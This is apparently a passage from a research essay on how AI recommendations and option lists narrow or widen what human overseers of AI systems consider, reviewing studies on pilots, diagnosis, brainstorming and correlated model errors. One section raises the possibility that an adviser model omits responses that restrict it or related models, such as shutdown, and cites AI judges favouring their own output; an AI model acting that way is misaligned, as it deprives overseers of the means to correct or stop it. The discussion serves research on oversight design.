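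Both experiments with pilots suggest that a recommendation can limit the questions people ask about their options more than the number of options they consider, which would make selection loss the larger problem. The pilots bound for San Antonio did not ask whether the forecast was wrong, and those bound for Hamburg did not ask where everyone else would land. But the pilots had a map of routes or a table of airports, which made alternatives easy to find. A responder with a chat window and one suggested remedy has no such aid, so a recommendation could reduce the number of options they consider by much more.

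Pilots given recommendations also decided no faster than those given continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was only marginally significant. Many of these pilots had already planned where to go and could use the recommendation to confirm their choice, while the others had to check it first.

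Continuous support might suit incident responders who watch an AI system for long periods. A display could keep showing them which earlier versions they can return to and which tools they can cut off. Such support would help less when the incident differs from the one they prepared for. The Hamburg pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing, so their plans helped little when the airport closed and they had plenty of time.

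### What recent experiments recorded

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested many forms of AI advice but mostly measured accuracy or agreement with the AI. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received an AI model's recommendations while predicting incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's analysis of each case did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned participants to five conditions, including a plain recommendation and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. Its main measures were how well the 290 people in the analysis could tell whether a text contained a theme and how readily they said it did. Neither measure shows which interpretations they examined.

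*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) comes closer because it used screen recordings of 12 clinicians. The nine senior clinicians moved back and forth through the patient's history to test the AI's risk prediction, while the three junior clinicians relied more on the AI's summary. The junior clinicians' accuracy was 60% with the AI and 73% without it, but with only three people that difference means very little. The recordings showed which evidence the clinicians looked at, and researchers running a similar study could also ask them which diagnoses or treatments they had in mind as they looked.

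Language models may also make it harder to see what a recommendation leaves out. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a shop stocks a definite range of products and a search engine ranks existing pages, whereas a language model generates the alternatives it presents. The Hamburg pilots could see the lower-ranked airports in the system's table, but a responder who asks a chatbot for a remedy has no such table to check.

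### Evidence for and against a person's own ideas

One proposed solution is for the AI to recommend nothing. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision aids to behave more like Prudence and calls this approach "evaluative AI". When he described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although people don't always make better decisions with the help they prefer.

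His example is a tool for diagnosing skin cancer that highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven without recommending one. A doctor who suspects one of them can see that the colour and scarring support it while the itchiness and uneven shape count against it, and can then examine another diagnosis.

The proposal is based on the view that people reason well when they quickly form an idea and then look for evidence against it. Miller cites a study by Rudolph in which the trainee anaesthetists who did this performed best. Those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every explanation did not do much better. Klein's fire commanders similarly imagined carrying out a response and looked for flaws. A tool that supplies evidence against a person's first idea would support this habit, while a recommendation gives them somebody else's idea to defend or attack.

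Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. Those conditions fit a release committee much better than a reviewer with forty requests a day. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence, and that the method will probably take more mental effort than following a recommendation.

Evidence about the options a person already has in mind does not necessarily lead them to new ones. A reviewer who asks for evidence about approving and rejecting the backup request could receive an excellent analysis of both and still not think of making a copy. Strong evidence against both might prompt the reviewer to keep looking, as in Simon's account of search. Miller also wants tools to suggest possibilities the person has missed, but a tool that does this supplies options as well as evidence.

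### What the tests of evaluative AI found

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence, without being told which price it supported. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

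| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others. But in a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one house strongly favored the wrong price, and everyone in the evaluative group chose that price.

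Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In the preregistered experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who received only a recommendation had the best average Brier score, 0.173. People without any help scored 0.200, and the evaluative group scored 0.230, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The differences were not statistically significant. People in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence, and 63% did so in every round.

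The accuracy of the AI could explain much of the disagreement. Le and colleagues deliberately chose houses so that the AI was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. From their figures, we can estimate how accurate an AI must be before a recommendation is the better choice. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Compared with a recommendation, the evaluative design made people 20.6 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong prediction and 6.6 points less likely to follow a right one. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer, the evaluative design would produce more correct answers only if:

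20.6(1 − a) > 6.6a

This holds when a is below about 76%. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who avoided the AI's wrong price would have chosen the other wrong one. The estimate also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI. Kornowicz's AI was right for 15 of 20 people, or 75%, so on this estimate neither design should have had much of an advantage.

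Neither experiment tested whether people thought of more options, because participants either chose among three prices or estimated a probability. Kornowicz found a possible sign of narrower thinking. When people described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, such as age or education, while the groups with AI averaged between 1.6 and 2.0. The evaluative group mentioned the fewest, so withholding the recommendation did not prevent the drop. But people may have considered characteristics they didn't mention, and considering fewer characteristics is not the same as considering fewer actions.

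### Better on average, worse in rare cases

The best argument for recommendations is that they may improve decisions even when they narrow the options considered. If an AI's suggestion is usually better than the overseer's own first idea, an overseer who takes it will usually do better, even if they consider nothing else. The pilots flying to Joliet benefited this way.

Rejecting good advice can also do harm. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a treatment aimed at people's concern for their image made them follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew the AI was 85% accurate. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, which implies that the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time.

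*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who did not. The tutors' expertise helped somewhat. When shown the AI's answer without an explanation, they were wrong on 66% of these questions, compared with 76% for the volunteers.

An invented example shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose 95% of a company's AI incidents are familiar and 5% are new. The best available response is always worth 100 points:

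| | Responder alone | Responder with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar incidents (95%) | 70 | 85 |
| New incidents (5%) | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 69 | 81.25 |

On these figures, the company should still use the recommendation, because it raises the average by about 12 points even though it makes responses to new incidents much worse. That would change if a bad response to a new incident could be disastrous. The gain on familiar incidents adds 14.25 points to the average (0.95 × 15), so the recommendation is worthwhile only if it makes the response to a new incident worse by less than 285 points (14.25 ÷ 0.05). Undoing the wrong software update is unlikely to do that much damage, but leaving an AI agent with access to payments while it empties customers' accounts might.

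The company could easily miss the problem. If it tested the assistant on 20 random incidents, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was new, in which case it would see only the benefit. It would do better to test familiar and new incidents separately and to include cases where the assistant's advice is known to be bad, as Layton and colleagues did with the flight to San Antonio.

As with trusting a first idea, relying on a single recommendation probably makes most sense for routine requests, if the AI has a good record on them, and least sense for major releases. Incident responders may not know whether an incident is familiar when the advice arrives, and they can't count on the AI to withhold its recommendation for an unfamiliar one. The flight-planning computer suggested the route between the storms just as it suggested the good routes, because its model didn't allow for an error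 in the forecast.

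## What happens when an AI supplies a list of options?

An assistant that recommends one remedy will sometimes recommend the wrong one, so the responder dealing with the misdirected refunds might ask for ten instead. If the list starts with undoing the software update and puts the right remedy, restoring the customer records, sixth, the responder can at least see it but might still choose the first.

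Studies of AI-written lists measure several different outcomes, and an AI can improve one while making another worse:

| Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Length | How many options one person has in view |
| Coverage | Whether that person's list contains the best option |
| Variety | How much different people's options differ |
| Choice | How good the option is that the person finally picks |

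Generation loss depends on which options the list covers, not on how many it contains. Variety makes no difference to someone who decides alone, but it matters to a committee that pools its members' ideas.

The participants in these studies diagnosed patients, invented toys, wrote stories or fought imaginary fires. None of them oversaw an AI system.

### Longer lists of diagnoses

The best evidence that an AI can widen the options people consider comes from medicine. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 doctors 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Two doctors worked separately on each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without any help. One then revised their list using search engines and other standard resources. The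 other could use these and AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical reasoning. The suggested opening question for AMIE was which ten diagnoses were most likely and why.

| | Doctors unaided | Doctors with search | Doctors with AMIE | AMIE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of list | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 33.6% | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |

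AMIE improved both the length and coverage of the doctors' lists, which took about seven minutes to revise with either kind of help. The table slightly understates AMIE's benefit because the reported figures imply that the correct diagnosis was on about 31% of the first lists in the AMIE group, compared with 36% in the search group. Doctors using AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 for those using search.

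Compared with search, AMIE put the correct diagnosis on the list about seven percentage points more often, but doctors ranked it first only one point more often. Most of the extra correct diagnoses were lower on the list. Correct answers in those positions could still help an incident responder, who can check several explanations against the logs, but they would be less useful to a reviewer who picks only one response.

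Doctors with AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone. They discarded suggestions they thought were wrong, some of which must have been right. McDuff and colleagues report that doctors tended to stick to their first lists, and suggest that having to write a list before getting help may have made this worse. When the researchers counted only as many of AMIE's diagnoses as the doctor had given for the same case, its coverage was still 59.4%, so its advantage did not come from its longer lists.

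The doctors were generating explanations, not actions, but the earlier formula for the refund incident gives a rough estimate of how much an incident responder might benefit. With the same illustrative values for turning explanations into remedies, raising the chance of having the true explanation from 31% to 52% would raise the chance of considering its remedy from 32% to 46%.

The gain may be smaller in real incidents. The published cases contained enough clues for a specialist to solve them, but a responder may have only some complaints and incomplete logs. The doctors were also generalists working on unusual cases, so they had a lot of room to improve. An expert reviewer answering a routine request may already know everything on the AI's list.

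### When everyone has the same idea

Studies of brainstorming have mostly measured the variety of ideas, and their results are less encouraging. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. Participants worked on creative tasks, such as choosing a gift or finding a new use for a household item, and each submitted one idea. Outside judges rated the ideas from people using ChatGPT as more creative on average than those from people who used web searches or had no help.

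The ideas were also more alike. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people working without AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine participants separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, and the researchers suggest this was because its task left little room for variety.

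Part of the convergence may have come from the users, because many typed similar questions and so got answers from much the same range. The same would be true of overseers who paste the same error message into the same assistant.

Getting more ideas from the AI does not necessarily prevent this. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no AI help, some could get one starting idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

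| Compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to other stories in the group | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

The similarity scale runs from 0 to 100, but stories written without AI differed by only 8.1 points from the least to the most typical, so the increases amount to about a tenth of the normal range. Writers who could request up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, and only a quarter asked for all five, so people offered a longer list may not read all of it.

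Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of many such experiments. The ideas of people working with AI were more creative by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53) than those of people working without it, but less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations (0.40 to 1.33). The diversity estimate is based on only six comparisons from four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's. The result held when any single comparison was removed, but the studies covered stories, research proposals and business concepts, and none involved coming up with ways to deal with an emergency.

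The gain in creativity went mainly to laypeople. Holzner and colleagues found almost no benefit for participants from universities or businesses. Doshi and Hauser likewise found that AI ideas helped the least creative writers most and barely helped the most creative. If overseers are similar, an AI's list would help a novice reviewer more than an expert one. But the doctors in McDuff and colleagues' study had 11.5 years of experience on average and still benefited.

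Seeing AI ideas can make a group's ideas more varied rather than more alike. In an online experiment, more than 800 participants saw examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before writing an idea. Those who saw many AI examples produced a more varied collection of ideas than those who saw no AI examples, although the individual ideas were no more creative. Participants had to write their own idea after seeing the examples, whereas someone using ChatGPT directly can submit its answer. This may partly explain why the ideas did not become more alike.

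### Five overseers with one assistant

An AI assistant can lengthen each person's list of options while reducing the variety across a team. Suppose five members of a release committee each think of five plans, two that everyone shares and three that are unique to that person. The committee has 2 + (5 × 3) = 17 different plans. If they all use the same assistant, each might instead end up with the same seven AI-written plans and one unique plan of their own. Each list has grown from five plans to eight, but the committee now has only 7 + 5 = 12 different plans.

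Fewer plans are a problem only if the lost ones include a good one. To see when this happens, suppose each member has a 30% chance of thinking of the best plan unaided, independently of the others, and the assistant's list contains it half the time. The result depends heavily on how much people still think for themselves:

| | Chance that one member has the best plan | Chance that at least one of the five has it |
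|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% | 83% |
| Assistant, members think as hard as before | 65% | 92% |
| Assistant, members' own chance falls to 10% | 55% | 70% |
| Assistant, members add nothing of their own | 50% | 50% |

Every member has a better chance with the assistant, even in the last row. But when the AI's list replaces much of their own thinking, the committee as a whole does worse. A study that tested members individually would find only the improvement.

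The medical study resembles the second row, because the doctors wrote their own lists before they saw AMIE's. Many of the people inventing toys may have been closer to the last row. This could help explain why the medical study looks encouraging and the toy study does not, although the two also measured different outcomes. McDuff and colleagues did not report how much the doctors' lists differed from each other.

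*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on AI and creativity, cautions against assuming that people become fixed on an AI's suggestion for the same reason that a group's ideas become more alike. Both can happen, but the evidence does not establish a single mechanism behind them. For example, five people could each consider the AI's list with an open mind and still end up with the same options.

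The problem can also affect separate organizations. If a hundred companies use the same customer-service agent and it develops a new fault, their responders may all ask the same assistant for remedies. If the assistant's list omits a good remedy, all of them may miss it, whereas if they searched independently, some would probably find it and could tell the rest. Relying on the same list might not worsen the average company's results, but it would make companies more likely to have bad outcomes at the same time.

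However, people should sometimes converge. If the assistant's list contained the best plan 95% of the time, a committee that relied on it completely would beat the 83% in the first row. If one fix for a fault is clearly best, a hundred companies with that fault should all use it. Variety is most valuable when the AI often misses the best option, as it may with a type of failure nobody has seen before.

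### Would different models give different lists?

A committee could try to restore variety by giving each member a different model. Whether this works depends on how similar the models' answers are.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

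These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how high two different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of unrelated answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same question will score higher than that simply because they share a topic and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, the typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8.

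So a large part of the similarity does not reflect shared ideas. Some similarity remains beyond that, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a "hivemind", but they do not claim to have disproved it.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds the missing human comparison. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. On this measure, using different models recovers about half of the variety lost by relying on one model instead of different people.

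Schaeffer and colleagues also found a reason to ask for a list rather than one answer. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. About 80% of answers mentioned a river. They then calculated the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would produce the same spread:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

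Here pᵢ is idea i's share of all mentions. The effective number was 6.2 for all answers but only 1.9 for the 617 that gave a single metaphor. The rarer ideas came mostly from 132 answers that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 ideas never appeared as an answer's only metaphor. So a model that almost always gives the same first suggestion can still produce others. However, five of the 15 models produced most of the lists, and those models might simply produce more varied ideas than the rest.

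*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) defines diversity by how many kinds of item a collection contains, how evenly they occur and how much they differ from one another. By this definition, the time metaphors were of many kinds but very unevenly distributed. Unevenness matters less to overseers who read the whole list, because a good option needs to appear only once. But ten remedies that all involve undoing an update would score badly on the third measure, and the earlier calculation with correlated options showed that such a list adds little.

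### Removing options on purpose

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that takes options away. This is the opposite of the approach discussed so far, which treats a longer list as an advantage if people can handle it.

Researchers had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some of its neighbours. The aim was to save as many tiles as possible. An AI they had trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the system greyed out those with low scores. Players could see the greyed-out tiles but not select them.

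To choose which tiles to leave available, the system rescales the AI's scores so that the best action has a score of 1 and the worst has 0. It always keeps the best, and keeps any other action a if:

score(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

The setting ε controls how much freedom the player has. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the player can choose between the first two, and with ε = 0.2, among the first three. At ε = 1 every tile is available, and at ε = 0 the player can usually do only what the AI would have done. W, a very small random bonus, makes the players' average results change smoothly with ε, so the researchers can find a good setting without testing every value thoroughly.

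At the best settings, around ε = 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who could choose any burning tile. They also did 2.3% better than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was much better than unaided players.

The benefit came from lower selection loss. All the burning tiles were already on the screen, so removing some of them could prevent bad choices but could not give the player a better option on any move. Players then improved the results by choosing well among the tiles that the AI rated almost equally. AMIE, by contrast, mainly helped doctors by adding possibilities.

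The 30% gain is large enough to take seriously. The 2.3% gain over the AI is less secure, because the researchers tried many values of ε and highlighted the best ones, which tends to overstate a result. They also acknowledge that the task was a toy game. People using this design should do at least as well on average as they or the AI would alone, since the system can always set ε to 1 or 0, but only if someone has found the right setting for the task.

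Finding it would be difficult in most AI oversight. The researchers could replay the same kind of fire thousands of times and count the surviving tiles. A company with many routine approval requests might do something similar if it could tell afterwards which responses were best. A team facing a new kind of incident has no record of similar cases, and the AI may give the right response a low rating because it has never seen the problem.

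Removing options also takes authority away from the overseer. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a filter on a high-risk system would have to keep powers such as stopping the system available, however badly the AI rated them. A less restrictive filter could list the AI's preferred responses first and keep the others one click away. The experiment does not show whether that would work, because players could not overrule the AI, and some might have made bad choices if they could.

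### Working out options together

An AI and a person could also build the list together. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people carry out a simulated control task that changed as they worked, and varied how much of the task the computer did. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

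One possible explanation is that people spent time comparing the computer's options with their own while the situation kept changing. If so, the result applies more to an incident responder who has to act within minutes than to a release committee with three weeks. The result also comes from one small experiment with 1990s automation, which could not answer questions about its suggestions.

Other ways of dividing the work between people and AI have had better results. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to help a fire chief plan the response to a building fire. The chief builds the plan, and the computer checks it for errors, shows which resources, such as ambulances, are available, and can suggest further steps. The researchers tested similar support in a different system, which students use to plan their courses. With checks and suggestions, users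 planned faster and were more satisfied than they were without support. But the researchers did not test fire chiefs, and faster planning doesn't mean that people considered better plans.

In each of the more successful designs, the person and the computer did separate parts of the work. Doctors wrote a list and then consulted the AI, players chose from a set the AI had already made, and students built a plan that the computer checked. This separation might be why these designs worked better than joint generation, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. A direct test would give people the same problem and vary only who does which part and in what order.

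### When the adviser resembles the system under review

Suppose the coding agent asks to delete the old backups because it wrongly assumes nobody needs them. The reviewer can't think of alternatives, so they ask another copy of the same model how else to free some storage. If that copy makes the same assumption, it may suggest compressing the backups, deleting only the oldest or setting up automatic deletion, but, like the agent, fail to suggest checking whether anyone uses them.

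The risk depends on how strongly the two systems' omissions go together. Let m be the share of cases in which each of them, taken separately, leaves out an important response. Let ρ be the correlation between their omissions. Then:

P(adviser leaves it out, given that the agent did) = m + ρ(1 − m)

If m were 20%, an adviser whose omissions were unrelated to the agent's would miss, on average, 20% of the options the agent missed. If the two always omitted the same options, the adviser would miss all of them.

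Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide realistic values for ρ, although they studied errors rather than omissions. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims and measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim. In one analysis, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With these values, the formula gives a failure rate of 49% for an adviser from the same family and 41% for one from a different family. Changing families would help a little, but both advisers would fail more than twice as often as one with independent omissions.

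Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in practice from pairing models from different families. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but whether they shared a family did little to predict the result.

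An adviser's accuracy can matter more than whether it belongs to the same model family as the agent. Suppose the agent misses an important response in 20% of cases and a related adviser does so in only 10%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, the adviser would also miss the response in about 32% of the cases where the agent does, compared with 41% for the unrelated adviser that misses 20% overall. Replacing a good adviser with a weaker one from another company could therefore leave more of the agent's omissions uncorrected.

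Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared ones can still fall. But people are also likely to check a capable model's work less often, so each shared mistake is less likely to be caught.

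Contradictions can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if the person checking doesn't know which. If two models accept both, they share an error. This check cannot detect a model that consistently gives the wrong answer. It is even less useful for omissions, because an adviser that never mentions asking the database team has made no claim to test.

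These studies show that models often make the same mistakes when they judge fixed claims or answer test questions. Extending this to oversight is an inference, because none of the studies compared the responses that related and unrelated advisers leave out, or checked whether the gaps match the faults of the system under review. An adviser that generally shares the agent's blind spots might still notice what the agent missed in a particular case, since the reviewer asks it a different question and can give it different information. The doctors in McDuff and colleagues' study noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards other diagnoses, though sometimes wrong ones.

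More worryingly, a model might leave out responses that restrict it or related models, such as shutting them down. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI judges prefer their own output, which could lead an adviser to rank the agent's original proposal too highly. That evidence falls far short of showing that models hide ways to stop them. Researchers could test for this by asking models related and unrelated to the agent to list responses to the same simulated incidents, then comparing how often their lists include a shutdown.

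Relying on the overseen model for ideas also creates a practical problem, because the responder may need to turn it off. In a week-long experiment with 61 college students, ChatGPT improved its users' performance on creative tasks, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had it. A responder who shuts down the misbehaving model could lose their source of ideas with several hours of the incident still to manage.

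## Which methods help overseers think of more good options?

A responder who has shut down the model that was supplying ideas can still ask colleagues, work through a set of questions or spend longer looking for options. Researchers have tested similar methods on parking shortages, personal decisions and a dispute at work. None of the studies discussed here tested them on people overseeing AI, so any claim that they help overseers is an extrapolation.

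### General prompts and single examples

In one Oklahoma experiment, Gettys and his laboratory gave students the parking problem and waited until they said they had no more ideas. The researchers then gave one group general strategies, such as finding more parking without building new spaces. They gave another group single examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together, and asked for similar ideas.

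| | Given general strategies | Given single examples |
|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds of solution before the cues (out of 6) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Broad kinds added afterwards | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Score for the value of their actions before the cues | 439.7 | 397.0 |
| Score added afterwards | 172.4 | 65.2 |

Students given a general strategy could usually think of a way to carry it out. Those given an example rarely worked out the strategy behind it, and mostly suggested small variations on it. Few of them thought of redesigning the car park or separating large cars from small ones. They probably had the knowledge they needed, since anyone who has squeezed another book onto a full shelf has used the same strategy.

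The gain in broad kinds is partly automatic, because a general strategy more or less names one of the six kinds. The gain in value is better evidence, and it was more than two and a half times as large with general strategies. But the researchers could write good cues because they already had a tree of solutions, which nobody has for a failure they have never seen.

For a reviewer, a prompt such as "Could you make this reversible?", which takes a few seconds to read, should therefore work better than a reminder that last week somebody copied the files first. Incident responders could use the four kinds of limit in O'Brien and colleagues' list of corrections (on users, rates, capabilities and uses) as general prompts.

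Another of Gettys's prompts helps people who have inherited someone else's explanation. Students tried to identify a place from three clues: people stay there only briefly, it has unusual smells, and it opens only during business hours. Students who were told that a bakery would fit tended to add pleasant places, such as a flower shop, while those who were told that a dump would fit tended to add places like a sewage works. The researchers then asked for an explanation that fitted the clues *for another reason*, and the bias almost disappeared among students who found one. These students may already have been more flexible thinkers, but the question takes only a moment to ask. A responder could use it when the previous shift says that last night's update caused the problem.

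Taking another side's point of view helped much less. In a simulated embassy siege, students played the French government, the guerrillas or the hostages. Every student listed what the government might do to free the hostages, and the role they played made little or no difference to their answers.

### Training and a week's rest

Gettys's team also trained students to analyse a problem before trying to solve it. After the students had worked on the parking problem once, they came back for a second session. One group learned strategies for analysing shortages, practised on a problem about starvation in India, and then used the strategies to examine their earlier parking ideas. A second group spent about as long memorising ideas from the first session, and a third went straight back to work on the parking problem.

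The trained group added 1.5 new kinds of solution on average, compared with 1.0 for the group that memorised ideas and 0.7 for the group that did neither. The difference between training and memorising could be due to chance, but the two groups clearly differed in which ideas they had. Trained students thought more about using existing spaces better, reducing the number of people who need to park, and indirect strategies, such as raising money or finding ways to come up with solutions. Students who simply started again mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas, such as more places to put a car park.

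An indirect strategy for an incident responder might be to phone the person who built the payment system. The training could help responders remember such strategies, but the parking and starvation problems both involve shortages, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help with a different kind of problem. The training also requires a session, which nobody can hold during an incident. Since memorising helped too, it might be worth having people review an old list before they add to it.

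A break alone helped less than general strategies did. In a separate experiment, students who returned after a week added an average of 0.9 new kinds of solution, about half as many as other students had added within minutes of receiving the strategies. Most of the returning students' new actions were variations on their earlier ones. Other research on creative problem-solving found that a break helped novices who were stuck on a misleading idea, but helped people with a lot of relevant knowledge only if they received hints during the break. A release committee with three weeks to decide should probably spend some of that time asking new questions, not just waiting for ideas.

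### One objective at a time

People can also write down what they want to achieve and look for ways to achieve it. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied important decisions in people's own lives. When the full set of alternatives was not obvious, people identified fewer than half of them, and the ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they found. If good alternatives were equally common among those overlooked and those found, people would overlook the best one more than half the time. In four further studies, using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of the alternatives people thought of. Bond and colleagues cite earlier research by Leon, who found that starting from values gave people a fuller picture of a decision than starting from alternatives.

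Considering objectives one at a time seems to help people think of more good options. In *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003) asked 120 students to help a lawyer whose supervisor had given her worse assignments after she turned him down romantically. Some students saw two conflicting objectives one after the other, some saw both together, and some saw neither. Those who saw them one at a time thought of more solutions, more kinds of solution and more solutions likely to meet both objectives.

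They also had to write solutions twice, once for each objective, so being asked a second time may explain part of the benefit. Students who saw both objectives together may have had a larger share of their solutions meet both. Showing both together could therefore suit someone with little time to sort through poor ideas.

A reviewer of the backup request might think of compressing the files or deleting duplicates when considering the objective "free some storage", and of asking the database team or making a copy when considering "keep anything people may need". Spending half a minute on each objective would be excessive for a routine command but reasonable for a permanent deletion.

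### Separate lists before discussion

Asking more people for ideas usually helps, but it matters how they work together. Gettys's laboratory tested this with the task of working out somebody's major from their courses:

| Who made the list | Average probability that it held the right answer |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.335 |
| Four people talking | 0.427 |
| Four people working separately, with their lists merged | 0.540 |
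| Someone who listed every reasonably likely subject | 0.906 |

Merging four separate lists added 0.205 to one person's result, and talking cost 0.113 of that gain. The pooled lists still fell far short of what independent thinkers would achieve. If each person had a 0.335 chance of finding the answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four found it would be:

1 − (1 − 0.335)⁴ = 0.80

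The actual figure was 0.54 because people tend to miss the same answers. The earlier example of five committee members assumed that they thought independently, so it probably overstates what a real committee would gain from pooling.

These students were generating explanations, but Gettys found similar results for actions. Pairs who discussed the parking problem did no better than one person alone, while merging two people's separate lists gave clearly better results. A third set of pairs worked in different rooms and saw each other's ideas on a screen, believing that a computer program had produced them. They generated 41% more actions than pairs who never exchanged ideas, but about two-thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations. Overall, they performed only 6.9% better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

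Other laboratories also found that talking reduces the number of ideas. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming*, tabulated earlier experiments, and in most of them groups that talked produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. The average quality of the ideas did not consistently differ. One suspected cause is that only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to wait.

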